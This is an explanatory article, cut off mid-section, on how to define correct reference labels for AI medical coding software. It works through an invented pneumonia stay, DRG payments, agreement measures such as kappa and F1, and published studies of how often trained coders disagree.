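# What counts as a correct answer for an AI medical coder when human experts disagree

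## What does a clinical coder decide, and what could make a code correct?

Medical coding turns a patient's record into standard codes for diseases and procedures. Hospitals and doctors put the codes on their bills, insurers use them to work out what to pay, and governments and researchers use them to count diseases. A clinical coder, trained in the written coding rules, reads the notes and picks the codes. An AI coder is software that does the same job, with or without a person checking the result. Developers train and test AI coders on codes that human coders chose. They call these reference labels, or the gold standard, and treat them as correct. But trained coders often choose different codes for the same record, so it is not obvious what the software should match.

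American coders use several code sets. For diagnoses, they use ICD-10-CM, the US version of the World Health Organization's list of diseases. The edition that took effect on 1 October 2026 has 74,879 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. For procedures during a hospital stay, they use ICD-10-PCS, which has 79,256 codes, according to ACDIS's *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*. Physicians bill for their own services with CPT, which has about ten thousand codes.

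### One record, from notes to codes

An invented patient, a woman of 78, arrives at the emergency department with fever, a cough and breathlessness. An X-ray shows a shadow in the right lung. The team admits her and gives her antibiotics and one dose of furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid. She keeps taking metformin for her diabetes. One blood test shows a sodium level of 131, a little below normal, but nobody comments on it or treats it. She goes home after four days. The discharge summary reads: "Pneumonia, probably pneumococcal. Acute diastolic heart failure. Type 2 diabetes, on metformin. Breast cancer 2009."

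The rules for coding this stay are in CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026). CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and NCHS is the national health statistics centre.

The coder starts with the principal diagnosis, the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible for occasioning the admission". Fever, cough, the X-ray and four days of antibiotics all point to pneumonia. Heart failure is also plausible, because it too causes breathlessness and the team treated it. CMS and NCHS describe it as unusual for two diagnoses to meet the definition equally well, but if a coder judges that they do and no other instruction settles the order, the official rules allow either one to go first.

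The coder then chooses the secondary diagnoses. A condition qualifies if it affected the patient's care by requiring evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing and monitoring. Heart failure and diabetes clearly qualify because the team treated both. A coder may add a history code for the old breast cancer if it affects current care, but the summary doesn't show whether it does, so careful coders might disagree about including it.

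The low sodium gets no code. Coders may not turn an abnormal test result into a diagnosis unless the physician has indicated that it matters. If the physician had ordered more tests or prescribed treatment for it, the coder could have sent a query, a formal question to the physician, asking whether to add the diagnosis.

The last decision is how specific each code should be. The coder has to use the most specific code that the documentation supports. Here, "probably pneumococcal" supports the code for pneumococcal pneumonia, because at discharge from a hospital stay a coder treats a "probable" diagnosis as if the physician had established it. "Acute diastolic" supports a much narrower code than "heart failure" alone would.

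| Words in the discharge summary | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, probably pneumococcal | J13 | Pneumonia due to *Streptococcus pneumoniae* (principal) |
| Acute diastolic heart failure | I50.31 | Acute diastolic heart failure |
| Type 2 diabetes | E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes without complications |
| On metformin | Z79.84 | Long-term use of oral diabetes drugs |
| Breast cancer 2009 | Z85.3 | Personal history of breast cancer (a judgement call) |

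### How one code moves the payment

Medicare pays hospitals for most stays by diagnosis-related group, or DRG, a payment category that covers the whole stay. Software known as a grouper picks the DRG from the diagnosis and procedure codes together with the patient's age, sex and discharge status, as CMS's *ERRATA* for the October 2026 version explains. There are 768 DRGs in fiscal year 2027, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, from an association of hospital finance staff. Each has a weight, which reflects how costly such stays usually are. Before adjustments for local wages and other factors, the payment is simple:

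payment = DRG weight × (operating rate + capital rate)

The principal diagnosis puts the invented patient's stay in the pneumonia family of DRGs, and the secondary diagnoses determine which DRG in that family applies. CMS classes some secondary diagnoses as complications or comorbidities (CCs) and more serious ones as major complications or comorbidities (MCCs). In CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026), a pneumonia stay with an MCC goes to DRG 193, one with only a CC to DRG 194, and one with neither to DRG 195.

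Her diabetes, metformin use and history of cancer are neither CCs nor MCCs, so without the heart failure code she is in DRG 195. Adding I50.31 moves her to DRG 193, because acute heart failure of a stated type, such as diastolic, is an MCC (Brundage Group, *Key Major Complications/Comorbidities (MCCs) and Complications/Comorbidities (CCs) as classified by CMS*, 2026).

The amounts below use the fiscal year 2026 weights from Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing table. They also use that year's Medicare rates, $6,752.61 for operating costs and $524.15 for capital, from IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*.

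| Pneumonia stay | DRG | Weight | Payment before adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an MCC | 193 | 1.3144 | $9,565 |
| With a CC only | 194 | 0.8059 | $5,864 |
| With neither | 195 | 0.6285 | $4,573 |

One secondary diagnosis more than doubles the payment, adding about $4,990. The payment also depends on how the physician words the diagnosis. If the physician had written only "heart failure", the coder would have had to use the unspecified code, I50.9, which is not an MCC. Hospitals therefore have a reason to press for fuller notes, but also to upcode, which means recording a more serious or better-paid code than the case supports.

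The order of the codes also matters. If the coder puts heart failure first, the stay moves to the heart failure family, where the top weight in the same table is 1.2838. That is close to the pneumonia figure, so this patient's hospital would gain little from the choice. Some principal diagnoses also cancel the CC or MCC status of particular secondary codes, and CMS lists them in an appendix to its manual.

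A code's effect on payment can change while patients stay the same. AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026) reports that the codes for homelessness and inadequate housing stopped counting as CCs on 1 October 2026. The change did not affect whether it is correct to record that a patient is homeless, but it removed a financial reason for hospitals to care whether coders do so.

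### Coding for the hospital and coding for the physician

The inpatient codes above go on the hospital's bill. The physicians who treated the patient bill separately for their own work, and coders call the coding for those bills professional-fee coding, or "profee". A profee coder chooses CPT codes for the services and adds ICD-10-CM codes to show the insurer that the services were medically necessary.

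Inpatient and profee coding differ enough that few people have experience in both. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) therefore hired a separate team of professional coders for each. The coders marked the text that supported each code in records from MIMIC, a public collection from one Boston hospital. The researchers warned that the two teams could give the same patient different diagnosis codes because the coding rules differ.

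The teams also drew on different documents. Discharge summaries supplied 87.3% of the supporting passages for inpatient codes but only 28.5% for profee codes, where physicians' notes and radiology reports contributed more. Some of that gap may come from the instructions, since Cheng and colleagues asked the profee team to mark all the evidence for a code and the inpatient team to mark only enough to support it. Even so, an AI coder that reads only discharge summaries would miss much more of the evidence for a physician's bill than for a hospital's.

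The rules for coding a "probable" diagnosis differ between outpatient visits and hospital stays. Suppose the patient had gone to her doctor's office the day before, and the doctor had written only "probable pneumonia." For office and other outpatient visits, CMS and NCHS tell coders not to code a diagnosis that the doctor describes as probable or suspected, so the coder would record the cough and fever instead. If the same words appeared in a hospital discharge summary, the coder would code pneumonia. Anyone scoring an AI coder therefore has to specify whether it was supposed to do inpatient or outpatient coding.

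### Three standards of correctness

People who call a code "correct" can mean at least three things by it.

- **The documentation standard:** the code follows from what the physician wrote, under the coding rules.
- **The clinical standard:** the patient really had the condition.
- **The audit standard:** the payer would accept the code if it checked the record.

A code can be judged by whether the notes support it, whether the patient has the condition, and whether an insurer would accept it. These tests usually give the same answer. The patient's diabetes is in the notes, she has it, and no insurer would dispute it. For the heart failure code, the tests can give different answers.

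Suppose a blood marker of heart strain and the ultrasound of her heart were both normal during the stay. Months later, a cardiologist reviews the case and concludes that the pneumonia explained all of her breathlessness. I50.31 is then wrong by the clinical standard but right by the documentation standard, because coders are not supposed to second-guess the diagnosis. CMS and NCHS write, "The provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient." The coder's choice does not depend on which clinical criteria the physician used or failed to use.

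Under the audit standard, whether the code is correct depends on what the reviewer checks. A reviewer who checks only that the physician wrote the diagnosis would let the code stand, but one who looks for clinical evidence would probably remove it and pay for DRG 195. The hospital would then lose nearly $5,000 even though the coder followed the rules.

By contrast, the patient did have low sodium, so a code for it would be true by the clinical standard. But no physician called it a diagnosis, so the coder was right to leave it out, and an auditor would have had good grounds to reject the code. An AI coder that added it from the laboratory results would describe the patient's condition accurately but break the coding rules.

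The pneumonia code, J13, can also name an infection the patient never had, if a culture result arrives after discharge and shows a different bacterium. It was still the right code for "probably pneumococcal". A payer has little reason to object, because J13 and the code for pneumonia of unknown cause lead to the same DRGs.

A set of reference labels can't meet all three standards in cases like these, so someone has to choose which one it should meet. A label taken from an old bill doesn't show which standard the coder had in mind or whether anyone audited it.

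### Measuring how far two coders agree

Researchers use several measures to compare coders with each other and to check AI coders against reference labels. Some of these measures suit a single decision, and others suit a whole list of codes.

Percent agreement is the simplest:

percent agreement = decisions on which the coders match ÷ all decisions

Suppose coders A and B each read the same 100 records and decide whether to code heart failure. Both code it in 20 records, only A in 10, only B in 5, and neither in 65. They match on 20 + 65 = 85 records, so their agreement is 85%.

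Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If a condition is uncommon, two coders who rarely record it will match most of the time even if they pick their records at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Coder A codes heart failure in 30% of the records and coder B in 25%. If each assigned the code at random at these rates, both would assign it in 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of records and neither would in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60. Observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

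A full coding job produces a set of codes, and the usual measures of agreement between two sets are Jaccard similarity and F1. Suppose coder A gives the invented patient all five codes in the table above. Coder B overlooks "probably pneumococcal", so uses the general pneumonia code J18.9, and leaves out the history of breast cancer. Coder B then has four codes, three of which match coder A's.

Jaccard = shared codes ÷ distinct codes in both sets together = 3 ÷ (5 + 4 − 3) = 0.50

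F1 = 2 × shared codes ÷ (codes in A + codes in B) = (2 × 3) ÷ (5 + 4) = 0.67

F1 is better known as the harmonic mean of precision, the share of proposed codes that are in the reference set, and recall, the share of reference codes that were proposed. If A's codes are the reference, B has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5, so F1 is again 0.67. Using B's codes as the reference instead swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. F1 measures how much the two sets overlap and doesn't show which coder was right.

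It also doesn't account for how similar two codes are. A and B agree that the patient had pneumonia and differ only over the bacterium, but both measures treat J13 and J18.9 as unrelated codes, so the disagreement lowers the score as much as if B had coded a broken leg.

To calculate micro-F1 over many records, researchers pool all the counts before computing F1, so common codes dominate the score. For macro-F1, they compute F1 for each code separately and average the results, so a rare code counts as much as a common one.

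Kappa works well for the heart failure question because each coder makes one choice from a short, fixed list, and it is clear what guessing would look like. Choosing the principal diagnosis is also a single choice, but from a longer list. Assigning a set of codes is different because coders can list different numbers of codes, and the codes depend on one another because ICD-10-CM prohibits some pairs and requires others.

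One could still calculate kappa by treating each of the 74,879 codes as a separate yes-or-no decision. Coders A and B then disagree on three decisions and agree on the rest, almost always because neither considered the code. Percent agreement is 99.996%. Kappa is 0.67, the same as F1, because with so many unused codes, the correction for chance only removes the matches on those codes. Cheng and colleagues chose Krippendorff's alpha as their main measure for a similar reason, since it allows a coder to attach several codes to one passage.

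## How often do trained coders agree on the same record?

Researchers usually measure agreement by asking a trained person to code a record that someone else has already coded and comparing the two answers. Published figures for agreement on the exact main diagnosis of a hospital stay range from under 50% to about 85%. The studies differ in who did the coding, what the coders read and what the researchers accepted as a match, so each figure should be reported with these details.

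### Recoding hospital and emergency records

The Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) writes Canada's coding standards and checks how hospitals apply them. For its *Data Quality Study of the 2015–2016 Discharge Abstract Database* (2016), four CIHI specialists visited 19 hospitals and recoded 2,152 charts. The software showed them the hospital coder's codes only after they had read the chart and entered their own. They then noted a likely reason for every difference.

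The specialist and the hospital coder chose the same condition as the main diagnosis in 93.3% of charts, and exactly the same code in 84.8%. In an earlier round, on 2009–2010 data, agreement was 76%, though the mix of patients was different. The later figure may be somewhat higher than a check of all stays would give. CIHI left most stays of more than 30 days out of the sample, and the hospital coders followed rules written by the organisation checking them.

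Emergency visits are shorter and give a coder less to read. In *Coding reliability and agreement of international classification of disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)*, Peng, Eastwood and colleagues sampled a random 1% of visits to 11 emergency departments in Alberta, which gave them 1,636 records. Auditors independently coded the main problem in each record. They matched the hospital coder on the first three characters of the code in 86.5% of records and on the first four in 82.2%. Kappa was 0.86 and 0.82, almost the same as the percentages, because two coders choosing from so many codes would seldom match by chance.

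Agreement at four characters ranged from 57.9% to 93.4% across departments. It was 91.1% in Calgary and 68.6% in Edmonton, but a single coding coordinator audited every Calgary record, while elsewhere students did the first audit and experienced coordinators checked it. The gap between the cities could therefore come from the auditors as much as from the hospitals.

Peng and colleagues compare their result with Australian hospital audits, where agreement on the principal diagnosis was about 86% at three characters of the ICD-10 code and 80% at four. Henderson, Shepheard and Sundararajan analysed two rounds of these audits, with 7,004 and 7,631 records, in *Quality of diagnosis and procedure coding in ICD-10 administrative data* (2006).

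In a more recent study at a Malaysian teaching hospital, a trained medical officer and certified coding experts recoded the principal diagnosis of 445 stays without seeing the original code (Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues, 2026, *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*). A senior expert settled any disagreements between them. The hospital's four coders had originally assigned the same code as the reviewers in 76.4% of cases.

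Agreement was far lower in a German comparison, in which 13 coding specialists coded 12 discharge letters. Two specialists gave the same full code for the principal diagnosis in 46.8% of pairwise comparisons, for a kappa of 0.42. Among 27 medical managers from hospitals, who coded 34 letters, agreement was 29.2% and kappa 0.27. A group of 118 students agreed most often, but they worked from lists of diagnoses instead of letters, so they didn't have to do the hard part, identifying the diagnoses. The specialists' sample was also small, so a few awkward letters could have lowered their figure.

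Intensive care stays are hard to code because a patient may have several failing organs and more than one plausible main diagnosis. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008) drew 100 records at random from a French research database. The doctor who treated each patient had already coded the stay. Two senior physicians from other intensive-care units then coded it again from the written summary, without seeing the original codes. All the physicians were supposed to follow the same national guidelines.

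Both recoders gave the treating doctor's main diagnosis in 34% of cases, only one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. On average, then, a single recoder matched the treating doctor in about 52% of cases. This was a lenient test, because Misset and colleagues counted a match wherever the code appeared in the recoder's list. Across all diagnoses, the three physicians shared only 18% of the codes, and 52% of the codes came from just one of the three. Kappa for the three together was 0.26.

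These were physicians, not clinical coders. The treating doctor also knew things about the patient that the summary may have left out, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two recoders read the same pages and still differed. Kappa between them was 0.82 for coma but only 0.42 for acute respiratory failure, the most common diagnosis in the sample.

### How much of the code has to match

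ICD codes form a hierarchy. The first three characters name a category, and later characters add detail such as the site or cause. Related categories form blocks, and blocks form chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. CIHI gives the example of a heart attack coded I21.1. A second coder who records I21.2 agrees that it was a heart attack but puts it at a different site. If the second coder records I20.0 (unstable angina) instead, the two codes share a block but not a category. If the second coder records R07.4 (chest pain), the codes are in different chapters.

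Coders agree less often when the match must be more exact. In CIHI's charts, the main diagnosis matched exactly in 84.8% of cases, at category level or better in 89.4%, and at chapter level or better in 94.7%. The drop was much steeper in the German comparison, where the specialists agreed on the chapter in 80.8% of comparisons (kappa 0.72) and on the full code in 46.8% (kappa 0.42). The managers' kappa for chapters was 0.71, so nearly all of the specialists' advantage was in agreeing on the more specific parts of the code.

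Another German study, larger and set in general practice, also found less agreement on more specific codes. In the study, 209 family doctors recorded the problems of 8,877 randomly selected patients on a standard form, and two raters coded each case. Average kappa for long-term problems was 0.69 at chapter level, 0.43 at three characters and 0.20 at four. For new problems it was 0.68, 0.38 and 0.17. Family doctors often see complaints before anyone has a firm diagnosis, which may be one reason agreement was so low at four characters.

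Comparing codes at a higher level, such as by their first three characters, makes coders look more consistent but can hide differences that matter. For example, I50.31 and I50.9, the two heart failure codes that led to different payments for the invented pneumonia patient, would count as a match because both start with I50.

None of the hospital studies above used the American code set, ICD-10-CM. It has more than four times as many codes as the Canadian version, which has about 16,000, so exact agreement could well be lower on American records than on Canadian ones.

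### Secondary diagnoses and difficult cases

Coders have more room to disagree about secondary diagnoses because they must also decide which conditions to code. CIHI's specialists confirmed 80% of the conditions that hospitals had recorded as present before admission and 77% of those recorded as arising later. Of the conditions that the specialists found in these two groups, hospitals had recorded 83% and 84%, respectively. CIHI attributes most of the uncertainty to whether a condition had contributed significantly to the stay. Coders also disagreed about whether a condition began before or after admission.

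The coders disagreed more about which conditions to code than about which code to use. When both recorded a significant diagnosis, they gave it the same code 92.8% of the time. Significant diagnoses include the main diagnosis and the secondary ones that affected the stay.

These results give a rough estimate of how well two people's full lists would match. The specialists confirmed 89.0% of the significant diagnoses that hospitals had reported, and hospitals had reported 91.4% of those that the specialists recorded. Multiplying each figure by the 92.8% exact-match rate gives about 83% and 85%, which is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.84 or a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72. The estimate is generous in one respect, because it counts a code as shared even if one coder made it the main diagnosis and the other a secondary one.

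Coders agree less often when they must also choose which condition to list first. Peng and colleagues cite older Canadian hospital data in which coders agreed on the first three characters of the main diagnosis code in about 77% of records. Agreement rose to about 85% when the comparison ignored the role each coder had given the diagnosis.

*Incidence of Clinical Coding Errors and Implications on Casemix Reimbursement* (2017), an audit of 464 records at a Malaysian teaching hospital, also reports errors more often in secondary diagnoses (81.3%) than in primary ones (49.8%). Part of the difference arises because a record with several secondary diagnoses offers more chances to make a mistake.

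Coders also record some conditions far more reliably than others when they are present. *Assessing the validity of ICD-10 administrative data in coding comorbidities*, a 2025 study from Alberta, compares hospital codes with chart reviews for 17 conditions. In 2022 the codes captured 89.7% of cases for the best-recorded condition and 3.0% for the worst. Some of the missing codes may be for conditions that reviewers found in the chart but that the coding rules did not require coders to record.

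Agreement also varies with the type of case. CIHI checked whether cases that hospitals had coded as harm arising during the stay still qualified after recoding. Of the childbirth injuries, 97.0% did, compared with only 77.2% of the cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sepsis patients tend to have complicated stays, and the specialists often had trouble telling from the chart what had happened and when.

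Coders can disagree even on very short notes. In *Leveraging Electronic Health Records in International Humanitarian Clinics for Population Health Research*, Draugelis, Hunnewell and colleagues (2025) had volunteer medical coders review 8,460 notes, averaging about 20 words each, from clinics for displaced people in Mexico. The coders passed an entrance test and received a manual written for the project, and then two of them read each note independently.

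When both coders gave a single diagnosis, they chose the same code 62% of the time. When both gave several, their lists matched completely in 14% of cases and had nothing in common in 22%. In one case, a woman had foot pain, but the note didn't specify which foot. One coder recorded pain in an unspecified foot, and the other recorded pain in the right foot.

Agreement fell as the notes grew longer, from 75% on notes of at most one word to 14% on notes of 29 words or more. The 75% is probably due partly to habit, since coders often gave a general-examination code when a note was nearly blank. Long lists of codes would also match less often even if coders were just as consistent about each diagnosis. If two coders agreed on each code 62% of the time, independently of the other codes, lists of two codes would match in 39% of cases and lists of four in 15%.

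Longer notes can still help if they state the diagnosis clearly. At the hospital that Azzeri and colleagues studied, coders matched the experts in 81% of stays when the discharge summary gave an explicit principal diagnosis, but in only 40% when the summary was vague, illegible or blank on that point. Experience made much less difference. Coders with ten or more years of service matched the experts in 79% of cases and the others in 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

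### Whether the second coder sees the first answer

Two people who code a record independently agree only if they choose the same code out of thousands. An auditor who can see the first coder's answer has the easier task of judging whether that code is acceptable. Several codes may be acceptable, and the auditor may also be biased towards the first coder's answer, so audits should report higher agreement. It is hard to tell how much higher, because none of these research teams had the same people code the same records both ways.

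CIHI's method combines the two. Its specialists entered their codes before seeing the hospital's, so the figure for exact matches on the main diagnosis comes from independent coding. But they could see both sets when they decided whether two different codes described the same condition, and that judgement affects the figures for secondary diagnoses.

Reviewers can disagree even when they are only grading an existing code. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026) studied 300 emergency visits in Tasmania, where doctors, nurses and other clinicians assign the codes. An emergency physician and a nursing research fellow each graded the codes on a five-level scale and gave the same grade in 69.3% of cases (kappa 0.52). The physician called 36 codes incorrect, compared with 12 for the research fellow.

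Tran and colleagues calculated accuracy only from the 208 visits on which the reviewers agreed. Of the codes for those visits, 66.8% received the top grade and 4.3% were clearly incorrect. Most of the others were too general or had too little supporting documentation. When the visits on which the reviewers disagreed are included, both reviewers gave the top grade to only 46% of the codes. The same reviews could therefore support a claim that two-thirds of the codes were accurate, that fewer than half were, or that very few were clearly wrong.

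Researchers can also raise the agreement rate afterwards by accepting near matches. In *Taking a closer look*, a trial of a diagnostic app in urgent care, two physicians reviewed 986 cases and agreed on at least one diagnosis in 68.0% of them. A third physician reviewed the rest and accepted 77 as close enough, such as when one physician had coded an injury to an unspecified body part and the other a leg injury. That raised agreement to 75.8%. The third physician did not accept another 43 cases in which one physician had coded symptoms, such as nausea, and the other had coded the illness causing them.

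### What retraining can do: the ICD-11 trials

ICD-11, the successor to ICD-10, took effect in January 2022. It lets coders join several codes into a cluster, for example to link an injury to the drug that caused it. Clusters can describe a patient more fully, but they also give two coders more ways to disagree.

For *Field testing a new ICD coding system* (2022), Eastwood, Southern and colleagues trained six clinical coders in Calgary with 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice. Two coders then worked through the same charts. After 40 charts, their agreement on the main condition (kappa) was 0.50. The trainers discussed the differences with the coders, brought in experts and continued the training. After 60 charts, kappa had reached 0.88.

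This is good evidence that practice and discussion can improve agreement between coders, but 0.88 makes that agreement look better than it is. It covers only the parent code, which names the broad condition without its details. The team also planned to train until kappa passed 0.8, so an unusually easy batch of charts could have ended training early.

The Chinese trial was much larger but has no agreement figure from before the training. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day online course for staff from 59 hospitals, followed by an exam with 25 short cases to code. The researchers compared one randomly chosen participant from each of 58 hospitals. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read on the same scale as kappa, was 0.79 overall, 0.85 for cases that needed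 a single code and 0.76 for those that needed more detail.

*Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain*, a 2026 research protocol, treats an alpha of 0.80 or more as satisfactory and one from 0.67 to 0.80 as tentative. The Chinese coders' alpha was just below 0.80, on an exam that did not require them to find diagnoses in a full chart. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier ICD-11 test in which alpha was 0.67 for four-character codes and 0.25 for complete codes.

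### Comparing the results

Pooling the studies gives a single figure but combines different tests. *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (Burns and colleagues, 2012) covered 32 British studies that checked routine hospital data against patients' notes or clinical registries. The median accuracy was 83.2%, according to Azzeri and colleagues, but individual results ranged from 50.5% to 97.8%. For injury codes, *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* (Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues, 2024) covered 27 studies. The mean kappa, which gave every study equal weight regardless of size, was 0.67, with a range from 0.48 to 0.93.

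The table groups the results by measure. Only figures for the same measure are roughly comparable, and even those come from different countries and kinds of record.

| Measure | Study | Coders and records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal diagnosis, exact code, % agreement | German comparison | Pairs of coding specialists, 12 discharge letters | 46.8% |
| Same | Azzeri and colleagues | Hospital coders and experts, 445 stays | 76.4% |
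| Same | CIHI | Hospital coders and CIHI specialists, 2,152 stays | 84.8% |
| Principal diagnosis, four characters, % agreement | Henderson and colleagues | Hospital coders and auditors, two Australian audits | About 80% |
| Same | Peng and colleagues | Hospital coders and auditors, 1,636 emergency visits | 82.2% |
| Principal diagnosis, full code, kappa | German comparison | Coding specialists; medical managers | 0.42; 0.27 |
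| Managed problem, four characters, kappa | German general practice | Two raters, 8,877 patients | 0.20 long-term; 0.17 new |
| Main condition, ICD-11 parent code, kappa | Eastwood and colleagues | Two clinical coders, 60 charts | 0.50, then 0.88 |
| Complete ICD-11 answer, alpha | Zhang and colleagues | 58 exam participants, 25 short cases | 0.79 |
| Share of all codes that three people chose | Misset and colleagues | Three physicians, 100 intensive-care stays | 18% |
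| Identical lists of several codes | Draugelis and colleagues | Two medical coders, 1,570 clinic notes | 14% |
| Same grade for a visible code | Tran and colleagues | Two reviewers, 300 emergency visits | 69.3% |

A reasonable estimate is that coders agree on the exact principal diagnosis of a complex hospital stay about 47% to 85% of the time. The top figure comes from CIHI's sample, which included few very long stays. Agreement for intensive-care patients is probably near the bottom of the range, since a single French recoder matched the treating doctor only about 52% of the time. The studies measured agreement on the complete list of codes in different ways, so they don't give a comparable range, but exact agreement on a whole list is clearly much rarer than agreement on the principal diagnosis.

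## When two coders disagree, is one of them wrong?

Agreement rates show how often coders differ, but not who is right. One coder may have made a mistake, but the two may also have read different documents, interpreted an unclear note or rule differently, or made different choices that the rules allow. Developers of AI coders should correct mistakes in the reference labels, but they have no good reason to mark software down for a permitted choice.

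### Four causes of disagreement

Some disagreements come from plain mistakes. *The impact of three discharge coding methods* (Tsopra, Peckham and colleagues, 2018) describes a coder at a hospital in Leeds who saw "LVH" in a patient's notes and recorded left ventricular failure. LVH stands for left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

*Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) found that mistakes were the most common cause of differences in coding. Two people annotated 20 short clinical texts using SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with about 300,000 codes, and the researchers compared their work with a version by two experts. Of the 247 causes the researchers recorded for the differences, 156 (63%) were "human issues", such as carelessness, gaps in medical knowledge and misread abbreviations.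 In one text, an annotator read "MVT", which stood for three cancer drugs, as multivitamins. Problems with the annotation guidelines were the next most common cause, with 38.

The share of mistakes is probably lower among clinical coders, because the annotators were doctors or final-year medical students who didn't need coding experience. The researchers also treated the experts' version as correct, which left little room for two right answers. Even so, the study shows that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. In 17 of 231 passages, the annotators agreed with each other but not with the experts.

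Coders can also disagree because they read different documents. Tsopra and colleagues studied this using 107 discharges from three respiratory wards. To make the reference list, the doctor in charge of each patient named the diagnoses from the case notes, and a coder turned them into codes. At least three weeks later, the same coder coded each stay again from the discharge summary alone. Two other coders used both the summary and the case notes.

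When the coder used the summary alone, 70% of the diagnosis codes were inaccurate, compared with 58% when coders also had the case notes. These figures include codes that didn't match the reference at four characters, codes that were missing and codes that didn't belong. Most of the improvement came from a drop in missing codes, from 52% to 41%.

Different coders did the two jobs, so the documents may not explain the whole difference. Most of the inaccuracy also remained with the case notes. When a doctor who didn't know the patient helped the coder with the summary, the inaccuracy rate fell to 60%, almost as low as with the case notes. Much of the information that seemed to be missing was therefore in the summary, but the coder couldn't interpret it.

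For example, one summary gave blood gas results that clearly showed acidosis, but the coder didn't code it. Under American rules, omitting it would be correct unless the physician had indicated that the result mattered. Some of the 70% therefore reflects a choice to judge codes by the clinical standard instead of the documentation standard.

Sometimes the record is ambiguous. One Leeds summary listed "stroke" for a patient who had had a stroke in the past. The coder and the doctor helping with the summary both coded a current stroke, but the reference list recorded a history of stroke. The summary didn't make clear that the stroke was old, though someone who guessed this from the context would have chosen the right code.

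Rules can be ambiguous too. For outpatient visits, American coders must record coexisting conditions that affect the patient's care, but they have to judge what counts as an effect. If a doctor treating a sprained ankle notes that the patient also has knee arthritis, one coder may think the arthritis influenced the doctor's advice, and another may not.

Finally, the rules leave some choices to the coder. The official CMS and NCHS guidelines (CDC, *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines*) state that coders "may" add Z28.310 for a patient who has had no COVID-19 vaccine, so one coder can add it and another can leave it out without either breaking a rule. But coders "should" add a code for homelessness if the record documents it.

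Coders normally leave out resolved conditions that have no bearing on the current stay, but CDC guidelines let a hospital require coders to include them. Coders at two hospitals could therefore both follow the rules and still produce different lists of codes for the same patient.

### When both answers are acceptable

Many machine-learning researchers treat differences between human labels as noise. They collect several labels for each item and keep only the most common one. Barbara Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this throws away useful information. Keeping one label makes sense when the question is whether a photo contains a bird, but less sense when it is whether a comment is toxic, because people can reasonably disagree about toxicity.

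Plank uses the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. Labels may vary because an item is ambiguous, the labeller is unsure or several answers are correct. She wants researchers to publish each person's labels and to stop scoring models only against a single answer. She accepts that some differences are errors, caused by lapses in attention for example, and says that telling these from real variation is an open problem.

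*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses labellers' reasons to distinguish error from variation. When people choose different labels for valid reasons, the difference counts as variation, but a label chosen for an invalid reason counts as an error.

Medical coding falls between the photo and the toxic comment. Coders have a long rulebook, and an auditor can reject their codes, so a sincere disagreement doesn't make both codes acceptable. Plank's argument fits best where the rules give coders a choice or the record has more than one reasonable reading.

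Even a permitted choice doesn't always reflect a policy, because a coder may include a code one day and leave it out the next. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these possibilities by treating a label as a measurement with several sources of error:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + labeller's stable tendency + momentary noise

A difficult item can mislead everyone. A stable tendency affects one person's labels repeatedly, while momentary noise comes from things like tiredness or distraction. To tell these two apart, researchers need the same person to label the same item more than once. If one coder always records vaccination status and another never does, they have different policies. If a coder records it in March but omits it when coding the same note in June, the difference is noise. Chew and colleagues also have a version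 of the model for tasks where the true answer can differ from person to person.

### Two sets of codes for the same notes

*Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Amazon researchers, applies these ideas to medical coding. It argues that much of what looks like error is coding style, meaning a coder's or site's consistent policy on what to code and how much evidence to require.

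The study starts with 110 outpatient notes that two teams had coded separately. The notes come from ACI-Bench, a public collection based on simulated conversations between doctors and patients. Software drafted the notes, and medical experts checked and revised them.

One set of codes, which Shing and colleagues call ACI-M, comes from *MedCodER* (Das Baksi, Soba and colleagues, 2024), for which an expert medical coder annotated the notes. The other, ACI-Y, comes from *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025), for which Yuan, Strong and colleagues had each note coded twice and used arbitration to settle the differences. Both teams worked from the same notes, so different documents can't explain why their codes differ.

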